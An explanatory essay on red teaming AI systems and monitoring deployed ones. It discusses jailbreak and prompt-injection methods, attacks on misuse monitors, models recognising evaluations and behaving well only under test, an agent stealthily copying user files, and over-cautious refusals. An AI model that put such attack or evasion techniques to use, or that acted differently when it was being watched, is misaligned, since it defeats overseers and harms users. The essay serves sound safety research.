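# Red teaming frontier AI: from attacks on models to the safety and monitoring of deployed systems

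## What red teams attack, and what they report

Red teaming means attacking something on behalf of the people responsible for it, so that they learn its weaknesses before a real attacker does. In AI, the term covers deliberate attempts to make a model, product or system break its developer's rules. A red team might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, or to trick an AI assistant into forwarding its owner's private e-mail. The companies that build large language models (neural networks trained on huge quantities of text, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) run such exercises before releasing a new model, and government institutes and academic researchers run their own. The published result is often the percentage of attacks that worked.

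### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) starts the history later, with the US military's Cold War simulations of the 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

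Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, began sending red teams against classified systems. The red teams gave the defenders (the "blue team") no warning, whereas defenders usually know about an ordinary penetration test, in which hired experts look for ways into a computer system. A red team might also telephone the help desk posing as an employee, or walk into the building, so the exercise tested people as much as machines. Verma and colleagues open their paper with a definition from this tradition, by Vest and Tubberville, in which the purpose is to measure "the effectiveness of people, processes, and technology used to defend an environment".

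*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI and security, still used the word in this broad sense, for planned attacks on an organisation's systems and practices, and suggested that AI would benefit from them. OpenAI began inviting outside experts to attack its models in 2022, starting with the image generator DALL-E 2 (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then, and that October an executive order by President Biden made the practice part of US policy.

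For generative AI, red teaming increasingly means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). Majumdar and colleagues regard this narrower meaning as a loss, because a practice that once questioned the plans and assumptions of a whole organisation now mostly looks for flaws in one component.

### One assistant, three targets

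*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the company Scale AI, distinguishes three things that people often lump together as "the AI". A **model** is a neural network trained to perform some behaviour. A **product** is an application offered through a user interface or a programming interface (API) for a particular use. A **system** is one or more products in their actual surroundings, including the monitoring, the engineering staff and the users.

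Suppose a large insurer buys an AI assistant for its offices. The assistant runs on a model, a very large file of numbers (its weights) that a computer uses to turn incoming text into outgoing text. The model by itself has no mailbox and keeps no record of earlier conversations. A software firm built the product around the model by writing a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types), connecting the assistant to staff e-mail and shared files, and enabling it to draft and send messages. The system is the product in use at the insurer, together with the three thousand employees who have accounts, the logs of their use, a small security team that looks at alerts, and the customers whose letters and attachments reach the assistant.

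Each level can have its own safety specification, a written statement of what a given model or product must and must not do. The insurer's specification might forbid sending one customer's file to another, while the model developer's probably has no rule that specific.

The boundaries are not always sharp. A video generator sold through a bare API, for example, is close to being both a model and a product. Authors also use the terms differently, which can mislead. Ahmad and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) use "system" for a model combined with its interface and other components, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues call a product. A "system" test in another company's document may therefore stop well short of including the insurer's security team.

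### Safeguards, and two kinds of attack on them

A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits misuse, and the insurer's assistant has several. One is built into the model through refusal training, in which the developer trains it to recognise and decline harmful requests. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers need specific examples of failure to train against, so they keep having to catch up as attackers find new ones.

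Other safeguards belong to the product. An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Both are typically separate, smaller programs. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they require extra computing and some attacks get past them. At the system level, someone can monitor accounts for signs of abuse and suspend them. Security engineers use the term "defence in depth" for stacking independent safeguards so that if one fails, another may still work.

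In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whose input gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts hand-made jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for instance through role-play. Others put the request into a form that the model can process but that its safety training hardly covered, such as a cipher or a language with little text online. Optimisation attacks use a program to search for wording that works. An attacker may also split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, or spread the attack over several messages (a multi-turn rather than single-turn attack).

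In a prompt injection, the user is more likely to be the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads, such as a web page or an email, and these make it act against the user's wishes. The attack is possible because the model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one body of text, with no reliable barrier between them. At the insurer, a claimant could submit a document with hidden text meant to make the assistant disclose somebody else's claim. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection. Direct prompt injection, where the user types instructions that override the application's own, overlaps heavily with jailbreaking.

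### Who is attacking, and with what

A threat model describes an attacker's aims, skills, budget, access and knowledge of the target. Older research on image classifiers used a simple threat model. The attacker could add any change δ to a picture as long as its size did not exceed a limit, written ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, with ε small enough that a person would not notice the change. The attack succeeded if the classifier then mislabelled the picture.

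Threat models for language models can't be that simple. Wang and colleagues list the questions a threat model has to answer, and the insurer example shows why they matter. Is the attacker a user, or an outsider whose text reaches the assistant? What does the attacker want the assistant to do, and what would the attacker gain? How many attackers are there, and how much computing power do they have? Do they know which model they are attacking, or could they find out? Can they try repeatedly?

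A resentful employee who wants customers' bank details might have a login that lets him type whatever he likes, which NIST calls query access, but every message carries his name. A fraudster outside the company might have no login but be able to put text where the assistant will read it, which NIST calls resource control. She may never see how the assistant responds. A safeguard that stops the employee, such as a filter on what users type, could be irrelevant to her.

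The sharpest difference in access is between attackers who have the model's weights and those who can only send it queries. With query access alone, also known as black-box access, the attacker submits text and gets text back, while the provider can keep logs, fix weaknesses quickly, or close the account. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, and the developer cannot monitor, repair or recall the copies. An attacker with the weights (white-box access) can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the model's output, and use that to search for a jailbreak. But the attacker rarely needs a jailbreak, because a little retraining is generally enough to break the safeguards, as Wang and colleagues note. A realistic threat model for open weights therefore has to include retraining.

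Some companies let customers retrain a closed model through an API without seeing its weights, which NIST counts as a form of control over the model. NIST also describes adversarial text that was found using an open-weight model's parameters but works on closed models too.

### An ordinary test, step by step

Most published tests target the model. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the American bank Capital One, describes the parts such a test needs. The example that follows is a hypothetical test of the model behind the insurer's assistant, and its numbers are invented.

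The red team starts with a set of perhaps 200 forbidden requests, covering weapons, fraud, harassment and so on. Public collections exist for this purpose. The model refuses nearly all of these requests when they are sent unchanged.

The red team then needs an attack method. Human experts can write inventive attacks by hand, but they are expensive and cover a limited range of attacks. Automated methods often use three models: an attacker rewrites the request, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker then uses the score to write another version. NIST points out that this loop needs only query access and no human help. Even many rounds may not form a conversation, since the target can receive each version as a new opening message. Purpura and colleagues treat this repeated rewriting separately from attacks that build on the target's earlier answers.

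The judge, a person or a program, decides whether an attack succeeded. The crudest judge searches the answer for listed words or phrases, which is easy to run and adjust but ignores meaning. A trained classifier works better on the kinds of harm in its training data than on new ones. Many teams now use another language model with written instructions as the judge.

At the end the red team counts. The attack success rate is the share of attacks judged to have succeeded:

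attack success rate = attacks judged successful ÷ attacks attempted

The reported success rate depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a team makes ten attempts at each of 200 requests, and the judge marks 80 of the 2,000 answers as successes, spread over 46 requests. The success rate is 4% per attempt, but 23% per request if one success in ten attempts is enough. Bengio and colleagues reproduce developers' figures for prompt injection that allow ten attempts. The rates fell over time for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but stayed relatively high. The rate also depends on how long the attackers keep trying. Wang and colleagues observe that a team that finds one successful jailbreak and stops will report a 100% failure rate, while a team that adds 99 useless attempts will report 1% for the same model.

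### What this test never touches

Most of the insurer's assistant is still untested. The red team sent its requests to the model through a bare API, with no mailbox to receive the fraudster's e-mail and no shared files to steal from. The model couldn't send anything, so a harmful answer was only text on a screen. If the software firm adds its own filters, the test bypassed them. No employee was using the assistant for ordinary work, so the test couldn't show whether it does damage when a well-meaning person asks for something slightly odd.

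The test also left out the security team. One account sent 2,000 forbidden requests and stayed open throughout. In the real company, someone might have closed it after the first dozen, or the alerts might have sat unread for a month. The 4% is compatible with either outcome. It could overstate the danger from the employee, whose account the company can close, and it has almost no bearing on the danger from the fraudster, who never needed an account.

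Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, propose that every exercise state what it tested, which safeguards were already in place, what threat model it assumed, which vulnerability it sought and how it defined success. The test above targeted a bare model with refusal training as its safeguard. It assumed an outside attacker who could keep trying without being banned, sought forbidden text, and defined success by a judge's verdict.

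Ahmad and colleagues compare the kinds of access OpenAI can give its outside testers. Testers can use a version without safeguards to learn what the model is capable of, and a version with safeguards to check before release whether they hold. Even the version with safeguards may lack the enforcement of usage rules and the detection and response that surround a live service. Only the deployed product has all of these, and by then the public is using it. Wang and colleagues nonetheless want research to prioritize the product's own rules and the deployed system over the robustness of the bare model.

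## The case for testing products against their own rules and realistic attackers

Zifan Wang, Christina Knight, Jeremy Kritz, Willow Primack and Julian Michael published Scale AI's red-teaming roadmap in June 2025. They ran no experiments for it. They wrote it for researchers who submit red-teaming papers to the large machine-learning conferences, and argue that those papers, taken together, pursue the wrong problems. They want red teams to test a product against its own written rules and to assume a realistic attacker. They also want research on whole systems, which depends largely on monitoring.

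### Why a test needs a written rule

The argument starts from the claim that whether content is harmful depends on how it is used. Wang and colleagues point out that public libraries and Wikipedia hold plenty of information that would help someone commit a crime. A tool for aspiring novelists might reasonably produce hateful or erotic passages that a children's maths tutor should refuse to produce. A picture of two people kissing may be harmless or malicious, depending on circumstances that no filter can detect from the picture alone.

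If that is right, products ought to differ in what they allow, because they serve different users under different laws and their makers have different businesses. Two products may behave in contradictory ways and both be correct. A test that used a universal list of forbidden requests, like the 200 in the invented test of the insurer's assistant, would then count the novelist's tool as broken when it is working as intended.

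A product can also be dangerous in ways that its model is not. Wang and colleagues mention tools that run code or make payments, conversational designs that keep people hooked, and combinations of AIs that are each safe alone. In its plain-language summary of the paper, Scale AI compares such combinations to household cleaners that become dangerous when mixed. Most existing tests would miss these dangers. The roadmap cites a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested models without accounting for the setting in which people would use them.

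So a red team should start with the product's safety specification and try to violate it. The team should know beforehand what its task is, what would count as a breach and how to measure one. This makes a vague worry such as "financial misuse" testable. At the insurer, one target might be to make the assistant send a claimant's bank details to an outside address, using only an uploaded document. The judge can check the outgoing mail. Breaches often vary in severity (a leaked surname is less serious than a leaked medical file), and Wang and colleagues expect graded scoring to suit most cases better than a yes or no.

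If a product has no published specification, they advise researchers to infer a plausible one from common industry practice or the developer's stated goals. They add that a jailbreak that works on many products is a reasonable baseline for what counts as a meaningful failure.

This reasoning is convincing for content on which sensible products differ, but weaker for content that no product should provide. Wang and colleagues themselves write that one set of bioweapon instructions may be more serious than a hundred minor violations, which only makes sense if some harms are bad everywhere. Feffer and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about its definition or seriousness, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if people agree that a properly working AI should never produce the material, as with private data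 or phishing e-mails. Of the 104 papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They thought dissentive risks received too much of the effort, and noted that attempts to suppress dissentive content had made some models so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

That partly supports the roadmap's criticism of vague targets. But Feffer and colleagues also classify bomb-making instructions as dissentive, and they acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum.

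### When the specification itself is at fault

Wang and colleagues themselves give the example of a company that may profit from an assistant that is fun and hard to stop using, even if it harms vulnerable users. If the specification permits such conversations, a red team that tests only for violations will not flag them.

Under the heading "Alternative Views", they concede that testing against a policy, though it gives results that others can replicate, may not capture the risks that AI poses to society at large. To study those risks, they suggest that researchers deliberately adopt a standard of harm, perhaps guided by an agreed industry standard, and document how AI breaks it. They acknowledge that somebody would have to decide what is harmful, and that legal definitions, common beliefs and the researchers' own assumptions may all be poor guides.

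Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) makes the same distinction. It was published in July 2026, after a meeting in Singapore that May, and lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of its examples of a bad specification is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training a chatbot to say what users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions, and the Consensus links such behaviour to psychosis, mental health crises and suicide. In April 2025, OpenAI's own evaluations reportedly missed excessive sycophancy in its model GPT-4o. Testing for rule violations cannot find sycophancy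 if the rule is, in effect, to please the user.

The best reply is in the roadmap's working practices, where Wang and colleagues ask red teams to probe beyond the specification for harms it omits and threats that have emerged since it was written. They give the hypothetical example of a company with no clear policy on hate speech, whose product refuses some of it and amplifies the rest. Such probing should help with gaps that the company would want to close. It helps less where the company's interests conflict with the public's, because the red team reports to the company.

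Some of the people harmed by an AI product don't use it and have no influence over its rules. Casper and Mindermann cite a UNICEF finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said somebody had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year.

### Attackers with limits, and attackers with the weights

Wang and colleagues argue for realistic threat models by pointing to image classifiers. After more than a decade of work, researchers still can't fully defend these classifiers even against image changes below a fixed size, a limit real attackers don't have to respect. Language models can be attacked in far more ways, so we may learn little about real danger from a study that doesn't justify its assumptions about the attacker.

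For an outsider who can only send queries, the roadmap's main demand is a limit on how many. An attack that needs thousands of openly harmful requests is unrealistic against a provider that can ban the account or repair the weakness halfway through. The invented figures for the insurer's assistant show how much this could matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 4%, and treat the attempts as independent, which real ones rarely are. An attacker whose account the company closes after 12 tries gets at least one success with probability

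1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 39%.

With ten accounts the same attacker has 120 tries, and the probability rises above 99%. A study that assumes limited queries therefore has to state how many accounts the attacker can open. It should also state whether the attacker could practise elsewhere first, for instance on an open-weight model that resembles the target.

Attackers who have a model's weights can simply retrain it, so testing clever prompts against an open-weight model means studying an attacker who has overlooked the easier method. Wang and colleagues make an exception for developers who attack their own models with full access in order to harden them before offering them through an API.

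The roadmap has little advice for developers who intend to publish their weights. Anyone who downloads a model can build a new product from it and decide what that product permits, so the original specification no longer binds anyone. Casper and Mindermann write that estimating the worst case requires examining what the model can do after malicious retraining. They add that such examinations are uncommon and that nobody yet knows how to do them rigorously. The best methods for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Filtering the original training data looks more promising. In an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues that the Consensus cites, removing text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than safeguards added later did.

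### Chatbots, voices, video and agents

Wang and colleagues apply their call for realistic testing to four types of product. For **chatbots**, they give multi-turn attacks priority over single-message ones. They argue that models trained to resist single-turn jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable over longer conversations, and that input and output filters also cope better with single messages. They see the harder single-message attacks as isolated flaws that developers can patch quickly, whereas a user with many turns can change the model's behaviour in more fundamental ways. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations gives attackers another target, which single-message tests would miss. Part of the evidence comes from Scale AI's own earlier experiments, so tests by other groups are important here.

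**Audio assistants** probably inherit the weaknesses of chatbots and add some of their own. Red teams sometimes turn written attacks into synthetic speech, but real callers have accents, switch languages mid-sentence, interrupt, speak sarcastically, or call from a room where several others are talking. If the insurer put its assistant on the telephone, a test with one clean synthetic voice would cover very little of this. The paper suggests that an attacker might also use tone or poor sound quality to get past a filter, but it does not measure this.

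**Video generators** can produce clips that start innocently and become harmful, as when a nature scene turns to gore. An output filter has to check many frames together with the sound, which is harder and more expensive than checking a paragraph. Historical events that are acceptable to describe in writing may be unacceptable to show as footage, so a video product needs its own rules. A video can also show someone how to carry out harmful instructions that text can only describe.

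In mid-2025, Wang and colleagues still thought cost was limiting mass misuse of video, though only temporarily. A year later, Casper and Mindermann reported that open models had made video deepfakes widely accessible. They cited an Internet Watch Foundation estimate that the number of photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. Such a large percentage suggests that the starting number was small, but the increase is consistent with the prediction in the roadmap.

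**Agents** are the most complicated case. An attack can reach them through a web page, an image, a sensor, the output of a tool or a trap set by another agent. Harm can also arise from steps that are harmless one at a time. For example, an agent may safely save a sensitive picture and have an e-mail account, but it should not e-mail that picture to the wrong person. The software that connects a model to its tools also has security flaws, for example in servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections.

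To test all this, researchers have to build imitation websites, virtual machines and simulated network traffic. Wang and colleagues predict that many will settle for oversimplified threat models. Results from testing a chatbot don't reliably carry over to an agent. Casper and Mindermann report research finding that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language model running as a chatbot. This is some of the clearest support for testing products, because the model is the same in both cases and only the system around it differs.

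### How to run such a test

The roadmap first advises red teams to test a product's safeguards together, as users will meet them, and also one by one if the team controls the product. Suppose the insurer's model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a separate filter catches 90%. If their failures are unrelated, 1% get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 10% get past and the filter has added nothing. A test of the combined product would show the final figure but not how much each safeguard contributed, so a strong filter could hide a weak model until someone switched the filter off.

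Testers imitate real use by taking the roles that people would have in that workplace. Wang and colleagues suggest that some act as ordinary office staff and others as intruders who have logged in to the company's workspace. The organisers should supply a realistic interface. If the product connects to the internet, they should also supply a sandbox, an isolated copy of its surroundings where mistakes do no damage, and report how far the sandbox falls short of the real internet.

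The attacks should vary too, because automated search, human experts and language models acting as attackers find different weaknesses. Models that reason step by step before answering also need attacks designed for them. Few universities can pay professional red teamers, so the paper recommends language models as a cheaper substitute, but it does not show that they find the same weaknesses as the professionals.

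No red-team test can fully match reality, and Wang and colleagues want researchers to assess the gap openly. The red team may have more skill than a real criminal, or less patience. If the real task is too dangerous to attempt, using a harmless substitute widens the gap. The model may also infer that the situation is an exercise and play along, for example if testers threaten its "family" or make other absurd claims.

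Models' ability to recognize tests was one consideration among several in 2025 and had become a research priority by 2026. Casper and Mindermann describe tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model remarked so often that it appeared to be in an evaluation that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A sandbox now has to seem real to the model as well as meet the engineers' requirements, and a model that behaves well in one may do so only because it recognized the test.

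### Social bias, and who gets to test

The roadmap's ranking of "abstract social biases or ethical principles" below product rules is its least comfortable part. Scale AI makes the case more bluntly in its summary of the paper, saying that biased output matters but that AI people can exploit to manipulate users, leak sensitive data or commit fraud poses greater risks. Neither the summary nor the paper gives figures comparing the two kinds of harm.

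Bias can cause concrete harm. Suppose the insurer's assistant summarises claims less favourably when the letter contains grammatical errors typical of immigrants. Customers would lose money without any attacker being involved, and a tester could measure the effect by sending pairs of letters that differ only in their grammar. By the roadmap's own logic, this bias belongs near the top of the list once the specification forbids it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who writes the specification and whether the people affected have any part in it.

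In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues ask whose values a test enforces. One benchmark in their survey measures agreement with Chinese values, while others may reflect those of the English-speaking world. A test against a developer's specification also involves a choice of values, because it adopts the developer's.

Feffer and colleagues also looked at who carried out the attacks in six publicly reported exercises. Crowdworkers with little time kept returning to harms that were easy to provoke and could leave harder areas untested. Internal teams have a conflict of interest that may keep them from ever advising against a release, while outside testers might give that advice but usually lack the power to enforce it. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues consider it difficult but possible to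 include marginalised people directly. They also point to earlier work by Friedler and colleagues (2023), who wanted concrete definitions of harm and other evaluations alongside red teaming. The critics' call for concreteness, at least, also appears in the roadmap.

Majumdar and colleagues propose the broadest scope for red teaming. They object to testing only what a company has already built, and divide the life of an AI system into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Before building starts, the red team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all, whom the project could affect, and what the system must never do. At the insurer, the red team might have asked why the assistant needs permission to send e-mail. During maintenance, it would examine the monitoring, including whether false alarms have worn out the people who read the alerts.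 The team would include engineers, lawyers, ethicists, specialists in the field of use, and people from the communities concerned, who may see harms that the engineers don't. It would also consider slow effects, such as changes in users' habits and in the workforce.

The roadmap's definition of a system already includes staff and users, so the two overlap. But Wang and colleagues take the product's existence for granted and give people outside it no role.

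Product tests have the advantage that another team can reproduce a measurable breach and a developer can fix it. A success rate cannot measure whether a company needed AI in the first place. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their programme requires organisational change and tools that do not yet exist, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI, whose behaviour is probabilistic. They also do not try the programme on a real organisation. They propose using knowledge of the organisation to shape the technical tests, and reassessing the larger risks when those tests find new vulnerabilities. The broad review would then help write the specification, and product tests would check whether the product meets it.

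### The Singapore agenda a year later

The Singapore Consensus agrees with much of the roadmap. Casper and Mindermann write that laboratory evaluations still translate poorly to real settings. They want every evaluation report to record the system version, environment, task, method used to draw out the behaviour, criteria for success, and assumptions that connect the result to an actual risk. Recording these details would meet most of the roadmap's requirements for a test.

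A companion report on agents supports this case more directly. It finds that governments are converging on the view that risk management should focus on an agent's capabilities, autonomy and operating context rather than on the underlying model or individual tools. It also says that model developers should attack the model before release, agent developers should attack the agent with its tools, and the organisations that deploy it should test their own connections and settings. Under this division, the insurer could not rely on the model developer's red team to find a security flaw in its mailbox. One of the more than 100 listed contributors works for Scale AI, so the two agendas are not wholly independent, but one contributor is unlikely to explain the agreement.

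They disagree about testing the bare model, which the Consensus does not make a lower priority. Casper and Mindermann say tests for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities could become critical within months. Some evaluators run these tests on versions of a model without refusal training, and no product specification can show what those versions are able to do. The Consensus also warns that the worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, which is equally true of product tests.

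On organisations and society, the Consensus is closer to the critics' position. It calls for assessments of the company itself, including whether staff escalate an alarming discovery or play it down in favour of other priorities, and reports that such audits are uncommon. It describes research on AI's effects on society as greatly under-emphasised, and wants that research to consider the estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI. Some of the evidence would come from sources that red teams do not examine. One study that Casper and Mindermann cite found that posts about emotional dependence rose sharply in a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it.

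Adding priorities to a consensus document is easier than ranking them. Wang and colleagues rank theirs because they think resources are scarce, with far less spent on AI safety than on capabilities. The Singapore agenda also raises the concern about funding, but it gives no guidance on whether a red team with one month and one product should spend the time on fraud, bias or what the model could do without its safeguards.

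## Why monitoring could stop harm that refusals miss, and when it cannot

Refusal training has to work on every harmful request. Wang and colleagues argue that this reliability is critical only where a single harmful answer could do outsized or catastrophic damage. Much realistic misuse needs the AI's help over many turns, and many harmful answers have no immediate consequences. A provider that keeps monitoring therefore has more chances to intervene after the model fails to refuse. The roadmap's third priority, system-level safety, rests on this argument.

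When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, the AI safety group Redwood Research worked out a more detailed version in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. It assumed that jailbreaks would keep working and asked how a company could still sell access to a dangerous model. It proposed checking customers' identities, monitoring what they ask, and banning or reporting those who attempt misuse.

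### Judging an action by its surroundings

A monitor can judge an agent's action only if it has enough information about where the action takes place. Wang and colleagues give the example of accepting a browser's offer to save a password, where the same click may be fine on a personal computer but risky on a public one. They want AI products to track the state of the world in which such actions take place. Red teams would then test the products in real and simulated environments that contain other agents and hostile material.

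The insurer's assistant might e-mail a claim file to an outside address. This is routine if the address belongs to the claimant's solicitor, but a serious breach if it belongs to the fraudster. A monitor without access to the customer records cannot tell which.

In an example from *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), an agent ran commands that created an upload folder and copied the user's pictures into it. A monitor given only the commands classified them as harmless, but it classified them as malicious when it was also given the agent's written reasoning, which described a stealthy transfer. The study's monitors detected malicious computer tasks less often than ordinary malicious prompts.

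### Whole conversations and whole accounts

Trajectory monitoring classifies the full record of a conversation or of an agent's actions, whereas most filters classify one message or answer at a time. Suppose an employee asks the insurer's assistant which customers are over eighty, then asks which of them recently changed banks, and then requests a polite letter asking someone to confirm account details. Each request has an ordinary explanation, but together they look like preparation for fraud. Wang and colleagues warn that red teaming at this level is slow and expensive, because testers have to construct long conversations that gradually weaken the model's refusals or add up to harm.

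User monitoring covers everything one account does, perhaps over weeks. If a small share of users sends a large share of the harmful requests, banning those users prevents much of the harm. The provider can also review requests after the user has received an answer, so it can use human reviewers or models that are too slow and expensive for a live filter.

Repetition makes even a weak monitor useful. As an illustration, suppose each step of a misuse has an independent 10% chance of detection. The chance that all *n* steps go unnoticed is

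0.9ⁿ.

For a misuse that takes 20 steps, this is about 12%. For one that takes a single step, it is 90%.

Redwood Research applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. It supposes that an attacker needs 100 answers from the model and that the company can afford to have people check the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. If the monitor has only a 5% chance of catching each dangerous query, the company still has a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker before the hundredth answer.

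Redwood Research raises an objection to its own calculation: more than 200 people might try, and one might escape detection. With exactly 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one escapes detection is about 70%. But monitoring would catch nearly all the others, and the company would notice so many cases. Redwood Research suggests a rule requiring the company to close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations are open.

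The assumption that each step is detected independently is harder to defend. Suppose the monitor detects every step of one attack in ten and no step of the other nine. Its detection rate per step is still 10%, but a 20-step misuse goes unnoticed 90% of the time, just like a single step. An attacker who has found a disguise that works will keep using it, so real detection rates probably fall between this case and full independence.

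### A hundred cases in ten million

Misuse is rare in ordinary traffic, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 95 of the 100 (95% recall) and flags 0.1% of the innocent conversations (its false-alarm rate). It raises about 10,000 false alarms alongside the 95 real ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are real (its precision). At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 840 hours to read them all.

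A second, more careful monitor could check only the flagged conversations. With 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would leave about 86 real cases and 100 false ones, which reviewers could read in less than 16 hours. But it would miss nine real cases that the first monitor caught. These figures are also optimistic, because the 10,000 innocent conversations that reach the second monitor are the ones that looked most suspicious to the first. For example, a novelist's questions about poison could easily mislead both.

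Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, make the same point about rarity, and add that a provider can stop or escalate only a small fraction of innocent traffic. Yet their benchmark allows monitors a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, which would mean a million false alarms in the invented service. A limit this high can be useful for comparing monitors, but few providers could pay people to review that many alarms.

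Repetition also makes false alarms more likely for innocent users. If each harmless message has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering an alarm, someone who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. If the provider waited for three alarms before acting against an account, it would act against about 8% of such users, but its chance of catching Redwood Research's 100-query attacker would fall from 99.4% to about 88%. A single alarm may justify a closer look at an account without justifying a ban.

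### Responding before the harm is done

A provider that runs a closed model on its own servers can change the safeguards after release. Wang and colleagues call for rapid response, in which the provider detects a new attack in use and adds a safeguard against it before many people can exploit the weakness. This requires monitoring that detects the failure and safeguards that engineers can adapt without lengthy retraining. Redwood Research suggests automatically collecting jailbreaks from online forums, testing them and turning them into training examples for the monitors. A person would approve the changes, since attackers might plant misleading examples.

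*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could calculate whether its response is fast enough. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and novices who would need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm. It treats safeguards as obstacles that slow attackers down.

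Suppose a novice with an unprotected model completes *Q* harmful requests per day. Completing *r* requests then takes *r/Q* days. If getting round the safeguards for those requests takes another *E(r)* days, the chances of success are related by

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The novice makes the same progress but more slowly. For example, if 60 requests would take 20 days on an unprotected model and the safeguards add 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. To estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent, the company combines this delay with experts' estimates of how long such people are willing to keep trying.

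A red team measures the delay that bans cause. The company tells the testers whenever it would have banned an account and adds time to their score, but it leaves the account open because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, to set how much time is added. This would fix one defect in the earlier test of the insurer's model, where an account could send 2,000 forbidden requests without penalty.

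Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the company's limit, so a promise to respond within one month is enough. The inputs are illustrative, so the three months is not an estimate for any real product.

Some harms leave far less time to intervene. Pramod and colleagues describe an agent that drafts a phishing email at message 14 of a conversation and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 25 could prevent the theft, but by message 71 the data is gone and nobody can recall it.

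The benchmark therefore credits an alarm only if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the attacker achieves their goal. The median length of this window is ten messages for attacks that a user has split into innocent-looking requests, and two for prompt injections. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop either kind of attack, although it could still close the account or fix the weakness before another attempt.

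### Can an attacker get past the monitor too?

Wang and colleagues want red teams to attack the monitor as well as the model. The red team tries to complete a forbidden task without being detected, to find where the monitoring fails. The blue team then works to improve the monitor's recall and precision. Redwood Research's standard for its biological service is that experts should be unable to make even 50 varied dangerous queries without a very high chance of being caught.

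Such a test is necessary because a monitor may fail on the same requests as the model, like the filter that added nothing in the earlier example of the insurer's assistant. The share of harmful requests that gets past both is

P(model misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the model missed).

With the earlier miss rates of 10% each, the second factor is 10% if the failures are independent and 100% if they coincide, so the total could be 1% or 10%. Testing each safeguard separately would give a 10% miss rate for each in either case.

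A disguise that makes a request seem innocent to the model may also fool a monitor built on a similar model, so attackers have a reason to look for disguises that work on both. Redwood Research recommends combining different monitors, some of which would see only the question, only the answer, or a paraphrase. Hiding information from a monitor makes it harder to fool, but also makes its ordinary job harder. The plan also relies on banning people before they can learn by trial and error. Even with these measures, Redwood Research says that more robust individual models would help considerably, which applies to monitors too, since they are also models.

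### When one answer is enough

All this assumes that harm builds up over time. The best reason to keep working on the model itself is that a single answer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, there may be no second chance to detect the attacker, and the answer cannot be withdrawn.

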